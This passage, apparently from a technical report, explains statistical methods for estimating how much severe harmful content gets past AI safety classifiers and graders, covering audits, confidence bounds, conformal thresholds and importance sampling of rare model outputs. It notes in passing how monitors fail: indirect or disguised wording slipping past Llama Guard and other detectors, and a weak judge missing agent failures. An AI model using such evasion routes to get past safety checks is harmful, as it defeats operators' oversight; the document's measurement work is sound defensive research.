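Entesari and Fazlyab used quantiles to measure whether language models became more harmful after further training. They collected answers to 700 harmful prompts and used an automatic moderator to estimate the probability that each answer was harmful. For Qwen-3.5-4B, safety training reduced the share of answers above the moderator's threshold from 43.0% to 35.0%, but the 90th percentile of these probabilities rose from 0.707 to 0.738, which is a small increase for a test of this size.

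The harm values in that study are a classifier's estimates of how likely an answer is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. An answer that is certainly a mild insult would score higher than one that might be a recipe for nerve gas. An operator who wants quantiles of harm therefore has to grade how severe the consequences of each leak would be.

For a Llama model, the higher percentiles were near 1 whichever training method was used, which left little room to compare the methods, so the researchers reported the median instead. A median can be useful for that comparison, but it doesn't measure the tail.

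### Mean harm of the worst fraction

The mean harm of the worst items is less sensitive to exact cutoffs. Researchers in finance call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. To calculate it for the worst 1% of N items, sort them from most to least harmful and take the first k = 0.01 × N:

CVaR = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_k) / k

For A, the worst 100 items are 20 severe leaks and 80 medium ones, so the CVaR is (20 × 100 + 80 × 10) / 100 = 28. B's worst 100 are 30 severe leaks, 57 medium ones and 13 low ones, so its CVaR is 35.8. Unlike the 99th percentile, the CVaR reflects B's extra severe leaks.

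The fraction matters as much as the weights. A leaks only 2.95% of harmful items, so its worst 5% includes every leak and about 200 items that count as no harm. For both A and B, the mean over the worst 5% is therefore exactly 20 times the overall mean, so it ranks them the same way. The worst 0.1% contains only severe leaks for both classifiers, so its mean can't distinguish them. For A and B, CVaR adds information to the overall mean only for fractions between about 0.2% and 3%.

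*SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring the social harms of language models, uses the worst 5% for its main comparison. This cutoff is reasonable if many prompts have some measurable risk, but it would be a poor choice for a classifier that catches 97% of harmful items.

The formula for CVaR also needs care when many items have the same value. *SHARP* defines CVaR as the mean of all items at or above the chosen percentile. A's 95th percentile is zero, so this definition would include every item and give 0.313 instead of 6.26. Averaging exactly the k highest values avoids this problem.

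CVaR still depends on the severity weights, and easy items dilute it just as they dilute a percentile. The extra 10,000 items that A catches would lower A's CVaR at 1% from 28 to 15.2. An operator who expects the number of easy items to vary can average over a fixed number of the worst items, such as 100, instead of a fixed percentage.

### When the average should lead

A single average has several advantages. Most public benchmarks have no severity grades, so the average catch rate is often the only figure that allows a comparison with other classifiers. It takes less work to produce because nobody has to grade severity. It is also much more stable. Ten extra misses would raise A's average miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, but if all ten were severe, they would raise the severe miss rate by 20 points. An operator who chose a classifier by the severe miss rate alone could therefore pick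 one that scored well by chance. The next section explains how uncertain a rate based on so few items is.

For these reasons, the average is the better main figure for routine monitoring. If an update makes the classifier worse at reading one language, the average is likely to change long before enough severe items arrive to detect the problem from them alone. The average is also a good main figure when all harmful items are about equally bad, as with most spam.

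A report should lead with tail measures when a few leaks could do more damage than all the rest combined. The last column of the table of weights provides a rough test. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, severe leaks make up 18% of A's weighted leakage, so an average that ignored severity would miss fairly little. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, they make up 95%, and the average would miss almost all of the harm. Help with chemical or biological weapons clearly falls under the second case, so the decision whether to release a system that could give such help should rest mainly on results for the severe tier.

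The severe miss rate is usually the best tail measure to report first, together with the number of severe leaks, because neither depends on weights. CVaR is more useful when graders score harm on a fine scale and harm varies widely within the severe tier. Weighted leakage is appropriate when an operator has to trade one tier against another.

The operator can treat the average and the tail separately instead of combining them into one score. It can set a maximum severe miss rate before testing, reject any classifier that exceeds it, and use the average to choose among the rest. With a limit of 50%, the operator would reject B despite its better average. Entesari and Fazlyab apply the same principle to training. Their method improves a model's performance on a task while aiming for no more than 5% of safety examples to get worse by more than a fixed amount.

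## Estimating severe leakage from samples of real traffic

So far, the invented operator has simply known that its classifier misses 20 severe exchanges a day. A real operator has to estimate that number from a test set of severe items or from a sample of the traffic the classifier let through. Both methods tend to find very few severe misses, often none, and the miss rate can be surprisingly high even when the count is zero.

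### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a classifier catches all 60 items in a severe test set. If its true miss rate is p, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − p)^60. That is 55% for a true miss rate of 1%, and still nearly 5% for a true miss rate of 5%.

The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a chance of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n items and solving for p gives:

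upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 items, the bound is 4.9%. A quicker approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of items, which gives 5% here. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

To claim a miss rate under 1%, an operator needs to test the classifier on 299 severe items without a miss. If the classifier misses one, the operator needs 473 items in total. Claiming a rate under 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. It calculates that a model that produces harmful output for one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts.

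When the sample includes some misses, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson interval. It runs from the lowest miss rate that could plausibly produce as many misses as were observed to the highest rate that could plausibly produce so few. Classifier A missed 20 of 50 severe items, so its 95% interval is 26% to 55%. For classifier B, which missed 30, the interval is 45% to 74%.

The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether A is better, because both classifiers were tested on the same items. The operator should look at the items where they disagreed. If B missed the same 20 items as A and ten more, all ten disagreements favour A, and two equally good classifiers would produce a result that one-sided about once in 500 tests. If A and B missed completely different items, there are 50 disagreements, with 30 favouring A and 20 favouring B. Two equally good classifiers would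 produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

All these calculations assume independent items. If the 60 clean items were really 12 requests in five wordings each, and the classifier always treated the five wordings alike, the upper bound would be 22% instead of 4.9%. The bound also means little if the team used earlier misses on the same items to improve the classifier. It applies only to items like those in the test set. For severe content, experts or models wrote most of those items, so the operator has to look at real traffic to learn about real users.

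### Auditing unflagged traffic

An audit sample is a set of unflagged items from real traffic that graders check for misses. On the invented service, the classifier leaves 9,980,305 exchanges a day unflagged, and 20 of them are severe. If graders review 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random each day, they will find 0.02 severe ones a day on average, or about one every 50 days.

If graders review 10,000 exchanges and find no severe ones, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the severe share. That would be about 3,000 severe exchanges a day, or 150 times the true number. Graders would have to review 1.5 million exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding even one that is severe.

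Reviewers may not notice a problem from a single example. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes, for an audit of simulated traffic, that reviewers will recognize a new type of failure once it has appeared ten times. On that assumption, an audit of n exchanges can rule out only types with a share of at least about 16/n, instead of 3/n. The paper also allows for several new types at once, which raises the threshold to about 21/n if there could be 20 of them.

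Random audits work much better for estimating the average catch rate, at least on services where violations are common. The operator multiplies the number of flags by the precision to estimate how many were correct, estimates the misses from the audit, and calculates the catch rate from these two estimates.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes this calculation as a way to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of comments classified correctly, a simple keyword filter that Wei and colleagues ran on 1.7 million news comments was nearly 95% accurate, but it caught only about a third of the toxic ones.

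They call the audit result, which is the share of unflagged content that violates the rules, the "false negative rate". This rate divides by all unflagged items, whereas the miss rate divides by all harmful items. On the invented service, the first figure is 0.003% and the second is 2.95%, so an operator could make its classifier look about a thousand times better by reporting the first as the miss rate.

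Wei and colleagues also calculate that estimating a share to within 20% of its true value takes 9,508 random reviews when the share is 1% and 95,941 when it is 0.1%. By the same formula, estimating the invented service's severe misses to within 20% would take 48 million reviews, or nearly five days of unflagged traffic.

They tried the method on six Reddit forums by labelling 400 visible comments from each and looking for personal attacks. In r/politics, 7% of the comments were attacks, and moderators had caught at most 10% of all attacks. In r/legaladvice, the figures were 1.5% and 84%. (The catch rates are upper limits because Wei and colleagues had to assume that every comment the moderators removed was an attack.)

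The published confidence intervals look too narrow. The 1.5% for r/legaladvice corresponds to six attacks among 400 comments, but the paper gives an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. An ordinary interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, which would put the limit on the catch rate between about 70% and 93%. The sampling method Wei and colleagues used should narrow the ordinary interval somewhat, but not nearly enough to match the published one.

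### Sampling by score band

In stratified sampling, the operator divides unflagged traffic into bands by classifier score, samples each band separately, and reviews a larger share of the bands where misses are likely.

Suppose 15 of the invented service's 20 severe misses are among the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. The operator spends 2,000 of its 10,000 reviews on that band and 8,000 on everything else:

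| Band | Exchanges | Severe misses | Reviews | Exchanges per review | Severe misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 15 | 2,000 | 5 | 3 |
| All others | 9,970,305 | 5 | 8,000 | 1,246 | 0.004 |

Because the operator has oversampled the top band, it can't simply count the misses it finds. It has to weight each one by the inverse of the probability π that graders would review it:

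estimated severe misses = sum of 1/π over the severe misses found

In the top band, π is 2,000/10,000, or one in five, so each miss found there counts as five. Finding three misses gives an estimate of 15, with a 95% interval from 4 to 40. This is much better than the random audit, which would almost certainly have found none.

In the other band, finding nothing in 8,000 reviews still leaves room for up to about 3,700 severe exchanges. The random audit's upper limit was lower, about 3,000, because it drew all 10,000 reviews from the traffic as a whole. Sampling by score is a good way to find misses, but it does little to rule out large numbers of them.

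The weighted estimate is unbiased, but this only means that it is correct on average over many audits. About one audit in 250 will include a severe exchange from the lower band, which will add 1,246 to the estimate. Over thousands of audits, these jumps bring the average up to the correct total of 20. Nearly all audits will include no severe exchanges from the lower band and will give an estimate of around 15. An operator who publishes "15, with an interval from 4 to 40" has therefore described only the top band.

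This matters most for content that the classifier confidently misses. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas studied, for example, gave most of the attacks they missed scores near zero. If all 20 severe misses on the invented service scored that low, the top band would contain none of them. The audit's estimate would then fall to zero and look better than before, even though the misses would be harder to find and the limit for the other traffic would stay at about 3,700.

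One remedy is to choose the bands using a signal that doesn't come from the classifier under test. Suppose a search for the names of pathogens, toxins and laboratory reagents picks out 40,000 unflagged exchanges a day, including 16 of the 20 severe ones. Reviewing a random 10,000 of the 40,000 would find four severe exchanges on average, whatever scores the classifier gave them. The search would still miss exchanges in which users disguise their vocabulary, as in the "food flavorings" attack. A second classifier of a different type, or reports about particular accounts, may find some of these.

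Every exchange must have some chance of selection, whatever signal the operator uses, because weighting cannot account for misses in traffic that had no chance of being sampled. Pinterest ensures this by adding a small constant to each item's risk score before choosing its daily sample, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples chosen using the scores as in samples chosen by views alone.

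Relying too heavily on the scores when sampling can make estimates less precise. When the Pinterest team raised the scores to the fourth power in a simulation, 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. A few items with very low selection probabilities, and therefore very large weights, dominated every estimate.

A standard formula for dividing reviews between bands makes the number in each band proportional to the band's size times the standard deviation of its labels. With the true figures for the invented service, it would put 95% of the reviews in the lower band, where most of the uncertainty is. But the operator doesn't know the true figures, and a small pilot sample would contain no severe exchanges from either band. Wei and colleagues handle bands with no observed violations by adding one imaginary violation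 and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample. For content this rare, that makes the two bands look equally risky, so the formula divides the reviews in proportion to the bands' sizes. Their method reduced the labelling needed by up to half in their tests, but violations were much more common there, making up whole percentages of the content.

Another approach requires fewer reviews. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) uses a small labelled sample to estimate how likely an item is to violate the rules at each score, then applies that curve to all the unlabelled items. This works at scores where the sample contains violations. It will usually contain none at the lowest scores, so the estimate there depends on what the analyst assumes about the curve's shape.

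The scores may also be too coarse. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used Jev, the model that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested as a guardrail, to extract facts from Texas police reports on car crashes. It found that Jev gives probabilities to only two decimal places, which is too coarse for facts that appear in fewer than 1% of reports. If Jev scored nearly all of the invented service's unflagged exchanges 0.00, rounding alone could hide up to 50,000 harmful exchanges a day.

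### How platforms report what they miss

Social media companies have used audits like these for years, mainly to estimate prevalence, the share of views that are of violating content. YouTube's version is the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions. The rate excludes spam, and it goes up when YouTube bans a new type of content, even if viewers see the same videos as before.

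Google paid for an outside assessment of the method, *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021). It describes five bands of videos, four based on a classifier's risk score and one for videos that have no score yet. YouTube adjusts the number of reviews in each band daily, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests that 30 days might be better when rates are changing quickly.

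To test the design, Barnett used a hypothetical population in which 0.2% of views are violations and calculated how YouTube would divide 4,000 daily reviews. The lowest-risk band has 80% of the views but gets 52.5% of the reviews, and the highest-risk band has 1% of the views and gets 6.4%. The resulting estimate of the violation rate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 reviews to be as precise. Splitting the four scored bands into eight would lower the standard deviation only to 0.052 percentage points.

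YouTube gets a more precise estimate by averaging these noisy daily estimates over a quarter. For the first quarter of 2021, it reported a rate of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. Barnett endorses the method but didn't have access to the underlying data or evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. The assessment's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, which contradicts its own table and seems to be the margin of error.

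A rate of 0.18% is about 900 times the invented service's rate of severe misses, so YouTube's method would be less precise there. Meta has this problem with its rarest violations and publishes only an upper limit for them. The example it gives is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or four in every 10,000 views. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the same limit would be 4,000 violating exchanges a day.

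Meta warns that small changes in such a limit may not reflect any real change. Doubling the number of clean reviews halves the limit, even if users see just as much harmful content as before. Operators should therefore report the number of reviews with any limit they publish.

Meta's prevalence figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A chatbot operator can't leave out private conversations, because they make up nearly all of its traffic.

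Companies also publish a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that their systems detected before any user reported it. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Facebook, 2021) reports a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. Unlike a catch rate, the proactive rate doesn't show what the company is missing, as Facebook acknowledges. Its denominator is removed content, so posts that nobody detected don't affect it, and a company that ignored every user report would have a rate of 100%.

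### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

These estimates treat the grader's labels as correct. Real graders miss some harmful items and mark some harmless ones as harmful. Let θ be the true share of harmful items in a sample, r the grader's catch rate and f the grader's false-positive rate. The share q that the grader marks as harmful is then:

q = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

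θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful items, wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones, and marks 5.45% of a sample as harmful. The corrected share of harmful items is (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, along with a confidence interval, when the grader is a language model. The paper estimates the grader's two rates (90% and 1% in this example) from a calibration set, a separate group of items with trusted labels.

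*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, that is, when the grader barely distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones. If r is 0.55 and f is 0.45, for example, dividing by their difference multiplies any error in q by ten.

When severe content is very rare, even an excellent grader's false positives can greatly inflate the estimate of how much gets through. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly mark about 9,980 of the invented service's unflagged exchanges as severe each day, when only 20 unflagged exchanges really are. In the audit by score band, the grader would raise about two false alarms in the top band and eight in the lower one. Each of those eight would count as 1,246 exchanges, so the operator would estimate that nearly 10,000 severe exchanges were getting through each day.

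The correction subtracts these false alarms, but the operator would have to know f very precisely. If the true rate is 0.1% but the operator estimates 0.09% from a calibration set, the corrected estimate for all unflagged traffic will be about 1,100 exchanges a day too high. If the operator estimates 0.11%, the corrected estimate will be negative. The operator would need about a billion harmless items with verified labels to measure f with a standard error equivalent to ten exchanges a day.

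The practical solution is to have experts re-examine everything that the first grader marks as severe. In the audit above, that is only about 13 exchanges, so several experts can review each one. Care is especially important in the lower band, where one mistaken confirmation adds 1,246 exchanges to the estimate. If the experts wrongly confirmed even 1% of the false alarms, they would add about 100 exchanges to the estimate on average, five times the true number.

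Pinterest uses both methods. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the grader's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. When the measured prevalence jumps, it also has experts check the positives that most influence the estimate before it accepts the change as real.

Re-examining positives does not find the severe exchanges that the first grader passed. If experts have removed the false alarms, the operator can correct for these missed exchanges by dividing the confirmed share by r, the grader's catch rate. With a grader that catches 90% of severe items, three confirmed misses become an estimate of about 3.3. The operator needs to measure r on severe items like the ones the audit is looking for, because a language model grader may well miss the same indirect wording as the classifier. Its catch rate on ordinary severe items would then be too optimistic.

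The correction fails when a weak grader finds nothing, because zero divided by any catch rate is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that checked the work of an AI agent handling customer transactions. The judge recognized only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one case it reported no failures at all. When a grader finds nothing, it is more useful to divide the upper bound by r. For 8,000 clean reviews of the lower band, using a grader that catches a fifth of severe exchanges raises the bound from about 3,700 to about 18,700 severe misses a day.

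### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

The methods so far estimate the miss rate at a threshold the operator has already chosen. In conformal risk control, the operator instead sets the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the average miss rate at or below α.

The method needs a calibration set of n harmful items that the developers did not use to train the classifier. The operator raises the threshold as far as possible while keeping:

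(calibration items missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 items and an α of 5%, the classifier may miss four of them, because (4 + 1) / 100 is 5%. The threshold is therefore the fifth-lowest score in the set. If a new harmful item comes from the same source and is no different from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The classifier misses it only if it ranks in the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is 5%, however good or bad the classifier is.

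*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applied the method to screening orders for custom-made DNA. Companies that make the DNA compare each order with lists of known dangerous sequences, which works poorly for a toxin unlike anything on the lists. Hasan combined that comparison with two other signals, the judgements of five language models and a measure of how closely a protein's description resembles those of known toxins. Hasan then tested whether the system could detect toxins from a family of organisms (one group of snakes, for instance) that had been left out of training and calibration.

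At an α of 5%, the system missed no toxins in any of the ten families and wrongly flagged a harmless protein in only one family. But the test sets had only 5 to 29 toxins per family. Zero misses among 5 toxins is still compatible with a true miss rate of 45%, and zero among 29 with a rate of nearly 10%.

The guarantee does not cover false positives. When Hasan used only the comparison with known sequences, the method met its target by setting the threshold so low that it flagged every harmless protein.

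The size of the calibration set also limits how low α can go. Even with no misses, the left side of the rule is 1 / (n + 1), so a target of 1% needs at least 99 harmful items and a target of 0.1% needs 999. Hasan had 51 to 58 harmful items for each family, so could not guarantee a target below about 1.8%.

Those 99 items support a different claim from the 299 needed earlier to claim a miss rate under 1%. Conformal risk control limits the average miss rate over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and the threshold it produces may have a higher miss rate than the average. With 99 items and no misses, there is a 37% chance that the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 1%. The 299 items provide 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1% for the particular classifier and threshold that the operator is going to use.

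The guarantee is also an average over items. If the invented operator calibrated on all its harmful exchanges with an α of 5%, the classifier could miss every severe one and still meet the target, because only half a percent of harmful exchanges are severe. The calibration set should therefore contain only severe items. Even then, the classifier could miss every request about one weapon if such requests made up less than 5% of the set.

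The most serious limitation is that new items have to resemble the calibration items. Hasan's test deliberately broke this condition by holding back a whole family of toxins. To compensate, Hasan added a penalty for the difference between the scores of the calibration items and the test items, which raised the ceiling on the miss rate from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. The penalty is a rough approximation and could be too small. It also doesn't cover people who design an order to evade the system, a case Hasan leaves to future work.

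A change of wording may be enough to make the guarantee useless for a chatbot. At one fixed threshold, Llama Guard 3 missed 6% of Karne's blunt requests and 85% of the indirect versions. An operator who had calibrated on the blunt requests would have promised a miss rate of about 6%, and a penalty large enough to cover the indirect versions would have raised that ceiling to at least 85%. Recalibrating on severe requests from recent traffic would help if the operator could find a fair sample of them, but recalibrating only on requests the classifier already flags would never lower the threshold.

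## Estimating harmful outputs too rare to observe

Because models' responses are partly random, a test that records one answer per request can't distinguish a request the model always refuses from one it answers once in a thousand attempts. Users of a large service may well make that many attempts.

### How small probabilities add up

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a request produces a harmful answer. As with a clean test set, the chance that n independent attempts are all safe is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

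chance of at least one failure in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in ten attempts, 63% in a thousand, and 95% in about 3,000.

An average over many requests hides this effect. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests, with one answer each, finds one harmful answer. The model might always give a harmful answer to that request and never to the other 999, or it might give one to every request with probability 0.001. If a user picks one request at random and tries it 1,000 times, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 0.1% in the first case and 63% in the second. An evaluator has to sample each request repeatedly to tell the two cases apart.

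Many evaluations also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. This makes the answer repeatable, but a harmful answer that has a probability of 20% under random sampling may never appear.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much harmful output evaluators miss when they sample only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, none using a jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five open models. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

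| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe from one greedy answer, but they are ten points apart after 10,000 samples.

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests even if the model had refused every time. Olmo's result suggests the judge is more accurate than that, since a false-positive rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have produced a figure higher than Olmo's 17.9%. But the judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

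The wording of a request also affects how often a model answers harmfully, as Karne's tests showed. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts to 11% of the originals and to 61% of the most harmful paraphrases. A probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor estimate for the next user, who may ask for the same thing in different words.

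### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to 313 requests takes over three million answers per model, and it still wouldn't reliably detect a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from a different model, in which harmful answers are more common, and then corrects for the difference. It has four steps:

1. Make an altered version of the target model that refuses less often.
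2. Sample k answers from the altered version and grade each one.
3. For each harmful answer, calculate how likely each model was to produce exactly that text.
4. Weight the answer by the ratio of the two probabilities, add up the weights and divide by k.

With P(x) for the target model's probability of producing answer x, Q(x) for the altered model's, and h(x) equal to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not:

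estimated p = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Suppose the target model has only three possible answers to a request, a refusal and two harmful answers, A and B:

| Answer | Target model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.50 | 1.998 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0008 | 0.40 | 0.002 |

If the true probability of a harmful answer is 0.001, a hundred samples from the target model would have a 90% chance of containing none. A hundred from the altered model would contain about 50, each with a weight of 0.002, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. The standard error is about 10% of the true value. Sampling from the target model would take about 100,000 answers to be as precise.

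This example is close to ideal because the altered model makes both harmful answers 500 times as likely. Suppose it instead produced A with probability 0.4999 and B with probability 0.0001. A's weight would fall to 0.0004 and B's would rise to 8. In 99% of tests with 100 samples, B would never appear and the estimate would be about 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. In most of the remaining tests, B would appear once and the estimate would be about 0.08, 80 times the true value. The estimates would still be correct on average, but less precise than those from ordinary sampling.

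An operator running one of the 99% of tests would see no sign of trouble, because all the harmful answers would have the same small weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about importance sampling in general. The harmful answers that the altered model produces too rarely have the largest weights but are also the least likely to appear in the sample. Similar weights therefore can't prove that the altered model covers all the ways the target could fail.

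Long answers make the problem worse because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the target model were 1% more likely than the altered one to produce each of 500 tokens, the weight would be about 145.

Grading errors can also cause large jumps in the estimate. In the table above, a refusal has a weight of nearly 2, so if the judge marked one refusal in the sample as harmful, the estimate would rise by 0.02, which is 20 times the true probability. As in an audit of real traffic, experts should check the harmful verdicts with the largest weights.

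### How well the method has worked

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. To keep the weights stable, they chose an altered model fairly close to the target. The reduction in samples doesn't account for the work of building and choosing that model.

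The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to check the rarest cases. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The reference values also exclude requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The method sometimes gave far smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which are too small to confirm by ordinary sampling.

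Yang and colleagues tested their version of importance sampling on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. When the event was a particular token appearing, with a probability below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation used to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar classifiers. The tested events are also much simpler to define than harmful advice.

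In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and got less favourable results. The method's average estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. Liu and colleagues' own method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. It draws all its text from the original model, but periodically copies the partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts each answer's weight in the estimate to compensate.

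The rerun may not be a fair test of importance sampling. In the disinformation category, only 2.3% of the altered model's answers were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the target model's, so the alteration hadn't made harmful answers more common. Ordinary sampling also works well when harmful answers are this common. Averaged over five runs, as these results were, its estimate would have a standard error of about 9%.

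Liu and colleagues also show that estimates can become much less accurate when the definition of harm is widened after sampling. They used a model that writes children's stories and first counted only stories with a toxicity score of at least 5. When they lowered the cutoff to 3 and reused the same samples, the error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%. The altered model had specialized in the most toxic stories, so an operator who widens the severe tier should sample again.

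### Estimating what the classifier misses

Angell and colleagues measured how often a model produces harmful answers, not how often those answers get past a classifier. The same formula can be extended to leaks by counting only answers that are both harmful and unflagged. With c(x) equal to 1 if the classifier flags the answer and 0 if not:

estimated leak probability = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × (1 − c(x)) × P(x) / Q(x)

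In the first example above, the altered model produced 50 harmful answers with a weight of 0.002 each. If the classifier missed five of them, the leak probability would be 5 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.0001, or one leak in 10,000 attempts. Dividing this by the 0.001 probability of harm gives a miss rate of 10%. When the weights vary, the operator has to divide the total weight of the missed answers by the total weight of all harmful answers, because a plain count of five in 50 gives the miss rate for the altered model instead of the target model.

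The leak estimate is less precise because it depends on fewer answers. With five misses, its standard error is about 44% of its value, compared with 10% for the estimated probability of harm.

How the operator runs the classifier depends on what it reads:

- An input classifier gives every answer to a request the same verdict. If it flags the request, the leak probability is zero, and if not, it equals the probability of harm.
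- An output or exchange classifier has to score each sampled answer separately.
- A probe has to read the target model's activations, so the operator must run the sampled text back through the target. The altered model's activations could produce different scores.

The biggest risk is that the altered model produces the wrong kind of harmful answer. If it states harmful content bluntly while the target model would phrase it indirectly, the classifier will catch most of the sampled answers and the leak estimate will be too low. As with the missing answer B, the sample neglects some harmful answers, but here they are the ones most likely to leak. An operator can partly check for this problem by choosing requests whose answers leak fairly often, perhaps once in a few hundred attempts, and comparing the estimates with those from ordinary sampling.

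### Forecasting the worst request

Importance sampling estimates the risk of a request the operator already has. Once the service is running, users will send many others, and a few may be much more likely to produce a harmful output than any request in the test set.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad those requests will be. They call the probability p for a particular request its elicitation probability, and they forecast three quantities:

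- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n requests
- the behavior frequency, which is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer if users try each of the n requests once

The aggregate risk extends the earlier formula to requests with different probabilities:

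aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of curves, even if the shape of the whole distribution is unknown. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which scores become exponentially rarer as they get more extreme.

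The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which has no upper or lower limit. It then plots the ten highest scores in the test set, each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the points lie roughly on a straight line, and extending the line gives the score expected once in n requests.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. Here it falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to have an elicitation probability of about 13%.

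Such a forecast is very sensitive to small errors. If the 0.01 had been 0.005, the forecast would be 4%, and at 0.02 it would be 29%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still found that forecasts depended on which requests were in the test set.

The method was tested on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

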